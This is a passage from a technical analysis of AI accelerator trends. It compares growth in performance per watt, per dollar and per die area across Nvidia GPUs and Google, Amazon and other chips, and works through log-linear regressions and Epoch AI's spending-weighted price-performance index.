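This overhead lowers efficiency by 40% but need not affect its growth. If the factor had also been 1.7 for the H100, the gain from one chip to the next would be 1.6-fold with or without the overhead. If it had been 2.0 for the H100, the gain for the whole site would be 1.59 × 2.0 / 1.7 ≈ 1.9. Better cooling and power supplies can produce such an improvement only for a while, because the factor can't fall below 1.

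### Growth rates per watt

*Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Rahman, 2024), an analysis for Epoch AI, provides the best-known estimate. It uses a dataset of over 170 accelerators, including GPUs and TPUs, and measures 16-bit performance on matrix units where a chip has them. The efficiency of the leading chips had doubled about every two years. The H100, at 1.4 TFLOP/s per watt, and Meta's in-house MTIA accelerator, at up to 2.1, ranked highest. The H100 figure is its peak dense performance divided by its TDP of 700 watts, so the estimate is subject to the limitations of TDP.

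Epoch AI has since extended the dataset to over 180 accelerators. Rahman thought Blackwell chips might be even more efficient, depending on their power consumption. They are more efficient, but by less than the trend implied. Two years of 40% annual growth from the H100 would have given 2.8 TFLOP/s per watt in 2024. The B200 achieves 2.25, which is growth of 26% a year, and the B100 achieves 2.57, or 35% a year.

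One generation is too little to overturn a trend, and the five chips in the first table show that the growth rate depends heavily on the starting chip. Performance per watt rose 32-fold in the eight years from the P100 to the B200, or 54% a year, but only 5.4-fold in the seven years from the V100 to the B200, or 27% a year. The rates differ because the first matrix units, introduced with the V100, raised efficiency sixfold in one year without raising the power rating. A 40% trend lies between the rate that includes this jump and the rate that excludes it.

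Google's chips are a useful comparison because they had matrix units from the start. Jouppi and colleagues (June 2026) give the peak performance per TDP watt of Google's largest TPU systems over five generations. Their figure for Ironwood counts 8-bit operations and their figure for TPU v2 counts 16-bit ones, so the table adds a column that halves Ironwood's figure to match.

| System | Year | Performance per watt, as published | At 16 bits throughout | Annual gain since previous system, at 16 bits |
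|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 | 2017 | 1 | 1 | – |
| TPU v3 | 2018 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 80% |
| TPU v4 | 2021 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 40% |
| TPU v5p | 2023 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 3% |
| Ironwood | 2025 | 29.3 | 14.7 | 68% |

The published 29.3-fold gain over eight years is 53% a year. With the same number format at both ends, the rate is 40%, the same as Rahman's. This agreement between two vendors' chips is reassuring, but the gains were very uneven. TPU v5p was hardly more efficient than TPU v4, since peak performance per chip rose only 1.7-fold while rated power rose about 1.5-fold. Calculated in 2023, the rate would have been 32% a year.

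These are all ratios of two ratings. Jouppi and colleagues acknowledge that Google engineers, including one of the paper's own authors, had recommended a different standard in 2024, based on average power and goodput. Goodput is the rate of effective progress on a real workload, after subtracting time lost to failures and restarts. The relation between the two standards is

useful work per average watt = (peak / TDP) × (u × r / a),

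where u is the share of peak performance that the workload obtains while running, r is the share of time not lost to failures, and a is average power as a share of TDP. Google reported r = 93% for training its Gemini 2.5 model on TPU v5p systems. If the workload obtained 40% of peak while drawing 80% of TDP, useful work per watt would be 0.4 × 0.93 / 0.8 ≈ 47% of the rated value. Any change in these three terms from one generation to the next would add to or subtract from the 40% trend.

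Google's carbon accounts allow a rough check on peak performance per TDP watt. They give the emissions from operating each chip per 10¹⁸ operations actually used, which equal the emissions per unit of electricity divided by measured performance per watt. Before credits for clean-energy purchases, the figures are 793 grams for TPU v4, 712 for TPU v5p and 195 for Ironwood. If the emissions per unit of electricity were the same for all three, measured efficiency rose 1.1-fold from TPU v4 to v5p and then 3.7-fold to Ironwood. Peak performance per TDP watt also rose 1.1-fold in the first step. In the second, it rose 2.8-fold at 16 bits and 5.6-fold at 8 bits. The measured gain lies between the two, as expected if Google runs part of its work in 8-bit arithmetic. From TPU v4 to Ironwood, measured efficiency rose by the equivalent of 42% a year. In this case, peak performance per TDP watt in a fixed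 format was a reasonable guide to the long-run trend.

### Finding a price

Manufacturers publish power ratings, but most data-centre accelerators have no single list price. They are sold in large orders, often inside complete servers, at negotiated prices that depend on the customer, the volume and the date. Del Sozzo and colleagues found release prices among the hardest data to obtain. They relied on online databases and approximated the B300's price from that of a board with several chips.

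Epoch AI estimates what buyers paid for each chip around the time it began shipping in volume, using reported transactions, executives' statements and the value of known orders. Where these give only a range, it takes the geometric mean (the square root of the product of the two ends). It gives most chips a single price, but prices the H100 at $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. That decline alone raises the H100's gain in performance per dollar over the A100 from 1.3-fold to 1.5-fold.

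Prices for the A100 and the GB200 version of Blackwell can be worked out from the performance per dollar that Epoch AI reports relative to a $26,000 H100:

price = $26,000 × (chip's TPP / H100's TPP) / relative performance per dollar.

The GB200 version has 2.53 times the H100's TPP and 1.76 times its performance per dollar, which implies a price of about $37,000. The same calculation for the A100 gives $12,600 in late-2025 dollars, or about $12,000 in 2023. No comparable price is available for the B200 itself, so the gain per dollar in the second table is based on the GB200 version's $37,000 price and 2,500 TFLOP/s. Epoch AI's price data do not cover the V100.

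Mixing server and chip prices in one series can overstate progress, as the P100 shows. HMC Tech's *NVIDIA Tesla P100 Specs* lists $5,699 for the PCIe card. Nvidia's first server with P100s, the DGX-1, cost $129,000 for eight of them, according to AIwire (2016). That is $16,125 per chip, almost three times as much, because the server also contained processors, 7 terabytes of storage and networking. From the card to the GB200 version, performance per dollar rose 21-fold in eight years, or 46% a year. Starting from the server price instead gives 51-fold, or 64% a year, and the extra 18 percentage points would come from comparing a server price with a chip price.

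**Inflation.** A dollar in 2016 bought more than a dollar in 2024, so the same data yield a higher growth rate in constant dollars. The conversion is

1 + real growth = (1 + nominal growth) × (1 + inflation).

In Epoch AI's index of purchased chips, performance per dollar grows 45% a year in nominal dollars and 49% in constant dollars. The difference implies inflation of about 2.8% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues use nominal prices.

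Epoch AI and Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) both adjust for inflation with the consumer price index. Our World in Data explains that it uses this index of household goods because no comprehensive price index for AI goods and services exists, and because the consumer index at least measures what else the money could have bought. For a forecast, consistency matters more than the choice of index. Multiplying a budget in nominal dollars by price-performance growth in constant dollars counts inflation twice. At 2.8% annual inflation, the result would be about 30% too high after ten years.

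Many AI developers rent their chips by the hour, whereas Epoch AI and Our World in Data use purchase prices. A $26,000 H100 that runs continuously for four years costs 74 cents an hour, plus 7 cents for its 700 watts of power at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Rent must also cover the server, the network, the building, cooling, financing, idle hours and the cloud company's profit. Rent can fall sharply when a better chip appears, while the older chip's launch price in a dataset stays fixed. A trend in rental prices therefore partly reflects the supply of and demand for cloud computing, and could differ from the trend in purchase prices for years.

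On these figures, doubling an H100's energy efficiency would save its owner only a few cents an hour, so performance per watt matters mainly to developers whose sites cannot get more power.

### Chips that companies build for themselves

Google and Amazon design accelerators mainly for their own data centres and until recently did not sell them, so the chips had no market price. Epoch AI instead estimates what the companies pay their manufacturing partners by adding the partner's margin to the cost of components. Using these estimates, Google's TPU v6e delivers 5.9 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price, and Amazon's Trainium2 delivers 4.4 times. Nvidia's GB300, which is newer than both, delivers 2.3 times.

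Most of this advantage may come from comparing Nvidia's selling price with Google's cost. The price of a GB300 includes Nvidia's margin, which Epoch AI describes as relatively high, while the cost of a TPU includes only the smaller margin of Google's partner. If Google sold the TPU v6e for 2.5 times what it pays, the chip would offer the same performance per dollar as the GB300 (5.88 / 2.33 ≈ 2.5). That price would give Google a gross margin of 60%, which is high but not implausible for a successful chip designer.

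The choice between procurement cost and market price depends on what the forecast is for. Google gets its TPUs at procurement cost, so that figure is appropriate for estimating how much computing Google can afford, though a full account would add the expense of designing the chip. An outside customer pays a market price or a cloud rent. Mixing procurement costs and market prices in one series can distort the growth rate. If companies shift their spending from Nvidia's chips to their own, average performance per dollar jumps even when no chip improves. Those companies do save money by avoiding a supplier's margin, but they can remove that margin only once. Google and its partner Broadcom have begun to sell TPUs to outside customers, which should eventually provide market prices for a better comparison.

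### Performance density

Dividing performance by die area removes prices and power settings from the comparison. Performance density, which is TPP per square millimetre, was 0.6 for the P100, 2.5 for the V100, 6.0 for the A100, 19.4 for the H100 and about 22 for the B200. The 2023 American export rule uses this ratio as well as TPP, because a limit on TPP alone would let buyers assemble the same capacity from many smaller chips.

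Density, or performance per unit of die area, shows whether a chip is better or merely larger. The B200's 2.3-fold performance gain over the H100 is the product of a twofold gain in area from the second die and a 1.14-fold gain in density. A buyer could have obtained most of that gain by putting two H100s side by side, although the B200's fast link between its dies makes them easier to use as one. Using the five chips' transistor counts (15.3, 21.1, 54.2, 80 and 208 billion), we can split each generation's gain into three factors: die area, transistors per square millimetre and performance per transistor.

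| Step | Die area | Transistors per mm² | FP16 performance per transistor | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 to V100 | 1.34 | 1.03 | 4.28 | 5.9 |
| V100 to A100 | 1.01 | 2.53 | 0.97 | 2.5 |
| A100 to H100 | 0.99 | 1.50 | 2.15 | 3.2 |
| H100 to B200 | 2.00 | 1.30 | 0.88 | 2.3 |

Each step had a different main cause. The V100 gained almost everything from its new matrix units, the A100 from a better manufacturing process, and the H100 from both design and process. The B200 relied mainly on more silicon, and its FP16 performance per transistor fell by an eighth. Some of its transistors presumably serve the new 4-bit formats, which an FP16 comparison ignores. If its dies are smaller than the H100's, the estimated increase in die area is too high and the increase in transistor density too low, but the 2.6-fold rise in the number of transistors is unaffected. A trend line through these chips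 would treat the four steps as if they had the same cause, although the causes have different prospects. A third and fourth die would require larger packages and more power, while denser transistors depend on the next process node.

Area matters directly when factories are the bottleneck. The number of whole dies of area A on a wafer of diameter d is approximately

πd² / 4A − πd / √(2A),

where the second term allows for dies lost at the round edge. A 300-millimetre wafer holds about 63 dies of 814 mm², enough for 63 H100s or about 31 B200s. Before losses from defects, those H100s would provide 62,000 TFLOP/s in FP16 and the B200s 71,000. If AI companies were already buying every available wafer, replacing H100s with B200s would add only 14% to the computing capacity produced, even though each B200 is more than twice as fast.

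Performance density can also mislead. Nvidia switches off part of each die so that it can sell chips with defects. The H100 module uses 132 of the die's 144 processor blocks, while the PCIe card uses 114. In Nvidia's preliminary specifications, the card was 20% slower on the same 814 mm² of silicon, so its density was also 20% lower. Newer processes cost more per wafer, so a square millimetre does not represent the same resources in every generation. The measure also covers only the processor dies, but in Nvidia's carbon accounts for the eight-chip B200 board, memory makes up 49% of manufacturing emissions, and all processors and other integrated circuits make up 28%. When memory or packaging is scarcer than processor wafers, a gain in performance density is a poor guide to how many accelerators the industry can make.

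## Fitting a growth rate to released chips

A growth rate calculated from two chips depends on which two the analyst picks. Starting from the P100 instead of the V100, for example, doubled the estimated annual growth in performance per watt. Many studies therefore fit a trend to a larger set of chips, usually by log-linear regression, which finds the constant growth rate that best fits them all.

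### A regression worked by hand

The method assumes exponential growth,

Y = αe^(βt),

where Y is a quantity such as performance, t is time in years, α is the trend's value at t = 0, and β is the log slope. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line:

ln Y = ln α + βt.

Real chips lie above or below any such line, and least squares picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the chips. These distances are differences between logarithms, so they measure proportional errors. A chip 20% above the trend counts the same whether the trend is at 100 or 2,000 TFLOP/s. Without the logarithms, the newest and fastest chips would almost entirely determine the curve.

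Writing y for ln Y, and t̄ and ȳ for the averages, the least-squares slope is

β = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)².

The table applies this to the dense FP16 performance of four Nvidia chips. The average year is 2020.75 and the average logarithm is 6.297.

| Chip | Year | TFLOP/s | y | t − t̄ | y − ȳ | Product | (t − t̄)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | 4.828 | −3.75 | −1.468 | 5.507 | 14.06 |
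| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 5.743 | −0.75 | −0.554 | 0.415 | 0.56 |
| H100 | 2022 | 989 | 6.897 | 1.25 | 0.600 | 0.750 | 1.56 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | 7.719 | 3.25 | 1.422 | 4.622 | 10.56 |
| Sum | | | | | | 11.29 | 26.75 |

The slope is 11.29 / 26.75 = 0.422. This gives a growth rate of e^0.422 − 1 = 52.5% a year and a doubling time of 0.693 / 0.422 = 1.64 years. The line passes through 111 TFLOP/s in 2017, 395 in 2020, 920 in 2022 and 2,140 in 2024. The A100 is 21% below the line, and the other three chips are slightly above it.

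These distances also show how uncertain the slope is. If e stands for each chip's distance from the line and n for the number of chips, the standard error of the slope is

SE(β) = √[Σe² / (n − 2)] / √Σ(t − t̄)².

The standard error of the slope, SE(β), estimates how much the fitted slope would typically vary if the chips had happened to scatter differently around the same trend. The divisor is n − 2 because a line with two parameters can always pass through two points, so only the remaining chips provide information about scatter. For the four chips, SE(β) = 0.196 / 5.17 = 0.038.

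Analysts want the uncertainty of the growth rate, though, and not of β. The delta method converts one into the other by treating the conversion formula as a straight line near the estimate. A small error in β changes the growth rate e^β − 1 by e^β times as much, and it changes the doubling time ln 2 / β by ln 2 / β² times as much. Hence

SE(growth rate) = e^β × SE(β) = 1.525 × 0.038 ≈ 5.8 percentage points,

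SE(doubling time) = (ln 2 / β²) × SE(β) ≈ 0.15 years.

A 90% confidence interval extends 2.92 standard errors on either side of the estimate when the fit uses four chips, and about 1.66 when it uses a hundred. These multipliers come from Student's t distribution. The interval for the four chips' growth rate is therefore 36% to 69% a year.

The delta method is an approximation. Converting the ends of the interval for β directly gives 37% to 70% for the growth rate, nearly the same as the delta method's interval. For the doubling time, the delta method gives 1.2 to 2.1 years and direct conversion gives 1.3 to 2.2. Direct conversion is safer when the dataset has few chips.

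Four chips thus leave a wide range of possible growth rates, even though the line fits them closely. NVIDIA lists a preliminary figure of 4,000 TFLOP/s in dense FP16 for Rubin, below the 4,980 that the four-chip trend gives for 2026. Including Rubin lowers the fitted rate slightly, to 50%.

### A regression on 102 Nvidia GPUs

Del Sozzo and colleagues applied the method to Nvidia's whole data-centre range in a study that MIT's FutureTech group released in January 2026. The revised version covers 102 GPUs, from the C870 of 2007 to the B300 of 2025. The researchers compiled the list of GPUs from two online hardware databases, TechPowerUp and VideoCardz. They took specifications from Nvidia's white papers and data sheets where they could, and prices from the databases, Epoch AI and other websites.

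The researchers left out consumer graphics cards, which serve a different market, and "superchips" that combine a GPU with a central processor. They counted a GPU with two dies as one GPU. Nvidia's documents on recent chips are less complete than those on older chips, so the researchers had to infer some values. They derived figures for the B100, B200 and B300 from the specifications of eight-chip boards.

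The FP16 series uses FP32 performance as a stand-in until 2015, the FP16 rate of the general cores from 2016, and the dense FP16 rate of the Tensor Cores from the V100 onwards. The researchers put both kinds of core in one series because designers can give up some of one to make room on the chip for more of the other.

The FP32 series has a similar break in 2020. The V100 does 15.7 TFLOP/s in FP32. NVIDIA's data sheet for the A100 lists 19.5 TFLOP/s in FP32 and 156 in TF32 on the Tensor Cores. The series uses the TF32 figure, so it shows a tenfold jump, although FP32 throughput on the general cores rose only 24%.

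Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted every trend twice, once to all the GPUs and once to the best GPU of each year. To find the best, they averaged each chip's peak FP16, FP32 and FP64 performance and, for each year, took the chip with the highest average among those with a published price. This left 18 chips.

FP16 and FP32 dominate the average because they are much faster than FP64. For the H100, the three figures are 989, 495 and 67 TFLOP/s, so FP64 contributes 4% of the total. The rule also picks the best chip released each year, even if an earlier chip was better. By Nvidia's figures, the B300 averages 1,125 TFLOP/s, slightly less than the previous year's B200 at 1,137, because Nvidia removed most of the B300's FP64 hardware. For 2023, the rule selected the H100 NVL, a PCIe card. When the researchers later compared vendors and ignored prices, they replaced it with a faster H100 module, so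 requiring a published price had lowered the 2023 figure.

### The best chips against the whole range

The table below shows the two sets of trends. The entries for FP32 performance of the yearly best, FP16 per dollar of the yearly best, and FP16 per watt of all GPUs are derived from other rates in the study.

| Annual growth | All GPUs | Best of each year |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 performance | 62.3% | 68.7% |
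| FP32 performance | 51.4% | 57.8% |
| Memory size | 23.4% | 29.8% |
| Memory bandwidth | 22.6% | 29.6% |
| Release price | 14.8% | 22.7% |
| TDP | 4.6% | 8.6% |
| FP16 per unit of memory bandwidth | 32.5% | 30.2% |
| FP16 per dollar | 40.8% | 37.5% |
| FP16 per watt | 55.2% | 55.4% |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 7.8% | 5.6% |

The best chips improved faster in every measure of raw capability but more slowly per dollar, because their prices rose even faster. The 18 chips ranged in price from $1,300 to $55,000.

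A property of logarithms explains how both can be true. Since ln(performance / price) = ln(performance) − ln(price), the slope of the ratio equals the slope of performance minus the slope of price, provided that all three regressions use the same chips. For the yearly best,

β(FP16 per dollar) = ln 1.687 − ln 1.227 = 0.523 − 0.205 = 0.318,

or 37.5% a year. Compared with the whole range, the best chips gained 0.039 in the slope of performance but 0.067 in the slope of price, so they lost ground per dollar. The slope of their TDP rose by 0.038, which almost exactly cancels the gain in performance. Efficiency per watt therefore grew at the same rate in both groups.

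The 68.7% figure measures growth in the performance of a single chip, regardless of its price, which is useful for studying the limits of a single server. But a developer with a fixed budget buys fewer chips as prices rise. At 22.7% a year, prices rise 7.7-fold in ten years, so a forecast that applied performance growth to a fixed budget would overstate its computing capacity by that factor.

Memory bandwidth per dollar improved far more slowly, doubling every 9.2 years across the whole range and every 12.7 years among the best chips. For workloads that spend most of their time waiting for data, the relevant growth rate is closer to these than to 40% a year.

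How certain is the difference between the two groups? The study reports the sample size and R² of each regression, and these are enough to reconstruct approximate intervals. R² is the share of the variation in y that the line accounts for. In a regression on time alone,

SE(β) = β × √[(1 − R²) / (R² × (n − 2))].

The next table gives the resulting 90% intervals. The researchers used robust standard errors, which allow the scatter to vary between chips, so their intervals will differ somewhat from these.

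| Annual growth | All GPUs | Best of each year |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 performance | 58–66% | 63–74% |
| Release price | 12–18% | 21–25% |
| FP16 per dollar | 37–44% | 32–43% |

Only the price intervals are clearly separate, so it is well established that prices have risen faster for Nvidia's best chips than for the rest of its range. The slower growth per dollar is plausible but much less certain, because the gap of about three percentage points is well within the error of the two estimates. The two rates may differ, but these data are not enough to establish that.

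### One growth rate for eighteen years

The R² of 0.98 for the regression on the best chips' FP16 performance is weak evidence of a constant growth rate, because performance rose more than 6,000-fold over the period and almost any rising line would account for most of that variation. The regression also implies that a typical chip was above or below the trend by a factor of about 1.5.

Growth was slower than 68.7% a year both before and after Nvidia introduced Tensor Cores. FP32 performance, which stands in for FP16 in the early years, rose from 0.35 TFLOP/s on the C870 in 2007 to 10.6 on the P100 in 2016, or 46% a year. The researchers' vendor comparison lists Nvidia's best chip for each year from 2017 to 2025. A regression on the FP16 performance of these nine chips gives about 53% a year, assuming the A100X of 2021 was as fast as the A100 on which Nvidia based it.

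The fitted trend is steeper than either part because of the jump between them. On the V100, moving from FP32 on the general cores to FP16 on the Tensor Cores multiplies the speed by 125 / 15.7 ≈ 8. A sudden gain by a factor F, halfway through T years of evenly spaced data, raises the fitted slope by about

1.5 × ln F / T.

Comparing only the first and last chips would spread the gain from the jump evenly and add ln F / T to the estimated growth rate. Regression adds 1.5 times as much, because a jump in the middle puts nearly all the early chips low and nearly all the late ones high. With F = 8 and T = 18, the jump contributes 0.173 to the total slope of 0.523. Without it, the slope would be about 0.350, or 42% growth a year.

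The worked example shows the same effect on a small scale. Adding the P100 (21.2 TFLOP/s, 2016) to the other four chips raises the fitted rate from 52.5% to 69%.

One remedy is to estimate the jump separately. The equation becomes

ln Y = ln α + βt + δD,

where D is 0 for chips without 16-bit matrix units and 1 for chips with them. The regression then estimates ordinary growth, β, and the one-time factor, e^δ, together. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) made a similar separation. Among 47 accelerators, performance doubled every 2.3 years, or 35% a year, and the switch from FP32 to FP16 on matrix units brought a further tenfold gain. When Epoch AI introduced its hardware database, it likewise put growth in raw operations per second at around 20% a year and counted matrix units and smaller number formats as a distinct source of improvement.

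As with Huang's law, whether to exclude the jump depends on whether another gain of this size is likely. Eighteen years of data contain only one such jump in FP16, which is too few to tell whether they come every ten years or every fifty. Using 68.7% assumes that jumps will recur about as often as they did in this sample, while using 42% assumes that they will not recur. It seems better to state the assumption alongside the growth rate.

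### Many models from few designs

The regression on all GPUs gives every model the same weight, regardless of how many units Nvidia sold or how much the model differs from others. The dataset counts each of the six versions of the K40, a Kepler-generation chip, separately. It includes 16 differently named Ampere models but only four Blackwell ones, counting the B300. The number of versions reflects Nvidia's marketing and its customers' servers at least as much as the pace of technology.

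Equal weighting also counts chips that Nvidia made slow on purpose as much as any others. The H20, a Hopper chip with reduced performance for China, affects the fit in the same way as a chip that was slow because of a year of poor engineering.

The effect is strongest for power. A standard PCIe card can draw at most about 300 watts without special cabling, and 60 of the 102 GPUs have a TDP between 200 and 300 watts. Release year accounts for only 16% of the variation in TDP. The 4.6% growth rate averages over cards that have stayed under the same limit for years and server modules whose power has risen to 1,100 watts, so it describes neither well.

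The confidence intervals have a further problem, because the standard error formula assumes that each chip's distance from the trend is independent of the others. Chips from one generation share a manufacturing process and the same basic circuits, so if one Hopper chip is above the trend, other Hopper chips probably are too.

Duplicating the data shows how misleading this can be. Suppose each of the four chips in the worked example appears twice, perhaps because Nvidia sells it with two sizes of memory. The duplicates add no information and leave the slope at 0.422, but they shrink the 90% interval from 37–70% to 46–59%.

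A standard correction multiplies the standard error by

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the average number of models in each family and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The 102 GPUs belong to 12 families, so m = 8.5. If ρ is 0.5, the standard error is 2.2 times too small, and the interval for FP16 growth widens from about 4 percentage points on either side to about 9. The true correlation is unknown. Ordinary robust standard errors don't solve the problem, since they allow for unequal scatter but not for errors that chips have in common.

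Choosing one chip per year removes most but not all of the duplicates. The best chips of 2017 and 2018 were both the V100, with 16 and 32 gigabytes of memory respectively, and the V100S of 2019 was only 4% faster. The nine annual data points from 2017 to 2025 come from four main designs (Volta, Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell), so the effective sample size is closer to the four chips of the worked example than to nine.

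### Missing prices

The per-dollar trends for the whole range rest on 68 GPUs, because the researchers found no usable price for the other third. This would bias the result if the missing chips had improved at a different rate from the rest. The published rates allow a partial test. Among the 68 chips with prices, price grew by 14.8% a year and FP16 performance per dollar by 40.8%, so their performance must have grown by

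1.408 × 1.148 − 1 = 61.6% a year.

This is very close to the 62.3% for all 102 GPUs. The chips with known prices are therefore typical, at least in performance. The test can't show whether the missing prices rose faster or slower than the known ones.

An early version of the paper lists growth of 33% a year in FP16 performance per dollar in a comparison with Epoch AI's estimates. This looks like a mistake, because all four per-dollar rates in that comparison are within a percentage point of the growth rates per unit of memory bandwidth, and the revised version gives 41%.

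An error in a single chip's price has little effect on the fitted growth in price. If the price of the newest of the 18 best chips were 30% too high, the fitted growth would be too high by only about half a percentage point. Errors that drift over time distort it more. Epoch AI, one of the study's sources for prices, notes that the release prices in its hardware database leave out bulk discounts, which would cause this kind of error if the discounts had grown or shrunk over time.

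If buyers of the best chips paid the full listed price in 2007 and their discount then grew steadily to 30% by 2025, the true growth in FP16 per dollar for those chips would be 40.2% a year instead of 37.5%. That is almost the same as the 40.8% for the whole range. A modest trend in discounts, which no public dataset records, could explain most of the difference in growth between the best chips and the whole range.

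## Weighting chips by what buyers spend

Instead of counting every model once, an analyst can count each chip in proportion to the money that buyers spent on it. A chip that sells in the millions then dominates the result, and one that few customers wanted hardly matters. Epoch AI built an index of this kind in 2026. For each quarter Q it calculates

performance per dollar(Q) = Σ TPPᵢ × unitsᵢ(Q) / Σ priceᵢ × unitsᵢ(Q),

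where i runs over the chips on sale. The numerator is all the performance bought in the quarter, measured in TPP, and the denominator is all the money spent on it, in constant 2025 dollars. A chip's contribution to the numerator equals its performance per dollar times the money spent on it, so the ratio is a spending-weighted average of performance per dollar.

The index covers 24 chips: seven each from Nvidia and AMD, six of Google's TPUs, two from Huawei, and one each from Amazon and the Chinese designer Cambricon. Most of these companies don't publish unit sales. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's unit sales by splitting the company's reported revenue among its chips, using remarks on earnings calls, and dividing by estimated prices. The TPU estimates start from the revenue of Broadcom, which has the chips made for Google. Amazon has disclosed a total of 1.4 million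 Trainium2 chips, and the Huawei figures come from outside analysts.

A log-linear fit to the 12 quarters from early 2023 to late 2025 gives growth of 49% a year, or a doubling every 1.7 years. The 90% interval is 36% to 66%.

### Two quarters worked out

Epoch AI's table lists each chip's performance per dollar relative to an H100 at its 2025 price. Multiplying this figure by spending on the chip gives the performance bought, in billions of dollars' worth of H100s.

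| Quarter | Chip | Performance per dollar | Spending ($ billion) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | A100 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| | H100/H200 | 0.80 | 1.83 | 1.46 |
| | Other | 1.28 | 1.19 | 1.52 |
| | **Total** | | 3.78 | 3.47 |
| Q4 2025 | H100/H200 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| | GB200 | 1.76 | 15.51 | 27.30 |
| | GB300 | 2.33 | 32.03 | 74.63 |
| | Trainium2 | 4.38 | 1.34 | 5.87 |
| | TPU v6e | 5.88 | 1.63 | 9.58 |
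| | Other | 2.42 | 9.00 | 21.78 |
| | **Total** | | 60.12 | 139.77 |

The average dollar bought 3.47 / 3.78 = 0.92 in the first quarter of the series and 139.77 / 60.12 = 2.32 in the last. Weighting the last quarter's five named chips equally would give 3.07 instead, because Trainium2 and the TPU v6e would get 40% of the weight, even though buyers spent only 5% of their money on them.

In total, buyers acquired 40 times as much computing performance in the last quarter as in the first, but they spent 16 times as much money. The remaining factor of 2.5 came from efficiency, measured as performance per dollar.

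### Why the fitted line is steeper than its endpoints

The two quarters are 2.75 years apart, so on their own they imply growth of

(2.32 / 0.92)^(1 / 2.75) − 1 ≈ 40% a year,

well below the 49% from the fitted line. As with the jump from Tensor Cores, the line gives extra weight to changes in the middle of the series. Comparing the endpoints gives each of the eleven quarter-to-quarter changes a weight of 1/11, or 9%. A least-squares line through 12 evenly spaced points gives the change after quarter k a weight of k(12 − k) / 286, which is 13% for the middle change and only 4% for the first and the last.

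The index changed little at the ends of the series, falling by 6% from the first quarter to the second and rising by 2% from the second-to-last quarter to the last. Its two largest increases, about 25% each, came in the fourth quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, and they have weights of 12% and 11% in the line's slope. This pattern makes the slope steeper.

The early fall came from a change in what buyers bought, not from chips getting worse. In Epoch AI's unit data, TPUs made up about 15% of spending in the first quarter of 2023. In the next quarter, spending on H100s more than doubled and the TPUs' share dropped to about 8%. This lowered the average because the index values TPUs at what Google pays to procure them. Starting the series one quarter later raises the endpoint rate to 48% and the fitted rate to 57%. Including the first quarter, in which buyers spent less than $4 billion,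 therefore lowers the rate by eight percentage points.

Neither rate describes a steady trend. Epoch AI estimates that growth was 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly 100% a year. The interval of 36% to 66% comes from bootstrap resampling, which refits the line to many random redraws of the data. The interval is probably too narrow if the redraws treat quarters as independent, since the same few chips dominate neighbouring quarters and the series contains only one complete change of generation.

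A longer comparison happens to give the same rate. Epoch AI estimates that the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, in 2025 dollars, and performs about 200 times as well. That is a 37-fold gain in performance per dollar, or 49% a year over nine years. But the longer period includes the introduction of matrix units, so the match isn't independent support for the 2023–2025 figure.

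### Better chips, and the money that moves to them

The average can rise because a better chip goes on sale or because buyers shift their money to one already available. Hardly any of the growth came from chips becoming better value while on sale. If buyers at the end of 2025 had divided their money among the same chips as in early 2023, each dollar would have bought only about 15% more than it did then. Roughly half of that gain comes from general inflation, and the rest from the estimated fall in the H100's price.

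To separate new chips from the shift in spending, the average can be written as a product:

average = newest chip × (average / newest chip).

The first factor rises when a better chip appears, and the second rises as buyers adopt it. The table applies this to Nvidia's H100/H200, GB200 and GB300, leaving out the chips made for China.

| Quarter | H100/H200 share | GB200 share | GB300 share | Average | Newest chip | Average / newest |
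|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 100% | – | – | 0.90 | 0.90 | 100% |
| Q4 2024 | 72% | 28% | – | 1.13 | 1.72 | 66% |
| Q1 2025 | 31% | 69% | – | 1.50 | 1.73 | 87% |
| Q2 2025 | 19% | 52% | 29% | 1.76 | 2.30 | 77% |
| Q3 2025 | 8% | 33% | 59% | 2.02 | 2.32 | 87% |
| Q4 2025 | 1% | 32% | 67% | 2.13 | 2.33 | 91% |

Between the last quarter of 2024 and the first of 2025, the average rose by a third because buyers were moving from the H100 to the GB200, even though Nvidia released nothing better in that time. Over all five steps, the average rose 2.4-fold and the newest chip's performance per dollar rose 2.6-fold, so better chips account for all of the growth and adoption only delayed it. The flat stretch before mid-2024 is consistent with this, since the H100 already made up almost half of all spending at the start of 2023 and Nvidia had no successor on sale until late 2024.

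Extrapolation has to account for the limited amount that buyers can add to the index by moving their spending to chips already on sale. When the GB200 appeared, moving all H100 spending to it at once would have raised the whole index by 32%. At the end of 2025, moving all remaining H100 and GB200 spending to the GB300 would have raised it by only 7%. Further growth had to come from new products, and Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had not recognized any Rubin sales by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026. Nvidia's part of the index therefore probably grew slowly in the first half of 2026, and a forecast that assumed constant 49% growth would miss this slowdown.

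### Chips that pull the average down or up

Some buyers could not choose the best chip. Nvidia's H20 for the Chinese market has 15% of the H100's TPP but cost about $12,000, almost half the H100's price, so it offers 0.32 times the H100's performance per dollar. In the first quarter of 2025, the H20 accounted for 11% of all spending and lowered the index from 1.75 to 1.60.

The US government then banned exports of the H20 in April 2025, and sales fell to nothing by the end of the year. The index rose by 45% from the first quarter to the last. Without the H20 it would have risen by 33%, so part of the apparent progress in 2025 came from a trade restriction.

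Google's and Amazon's own chips, which the index counts at procurement cost, have the opposite effect. In the second quarter of 2025, the TPU v6e and Trainium2 accounted for 9% of spending but 24% of the performance, which raised the index by 20%.

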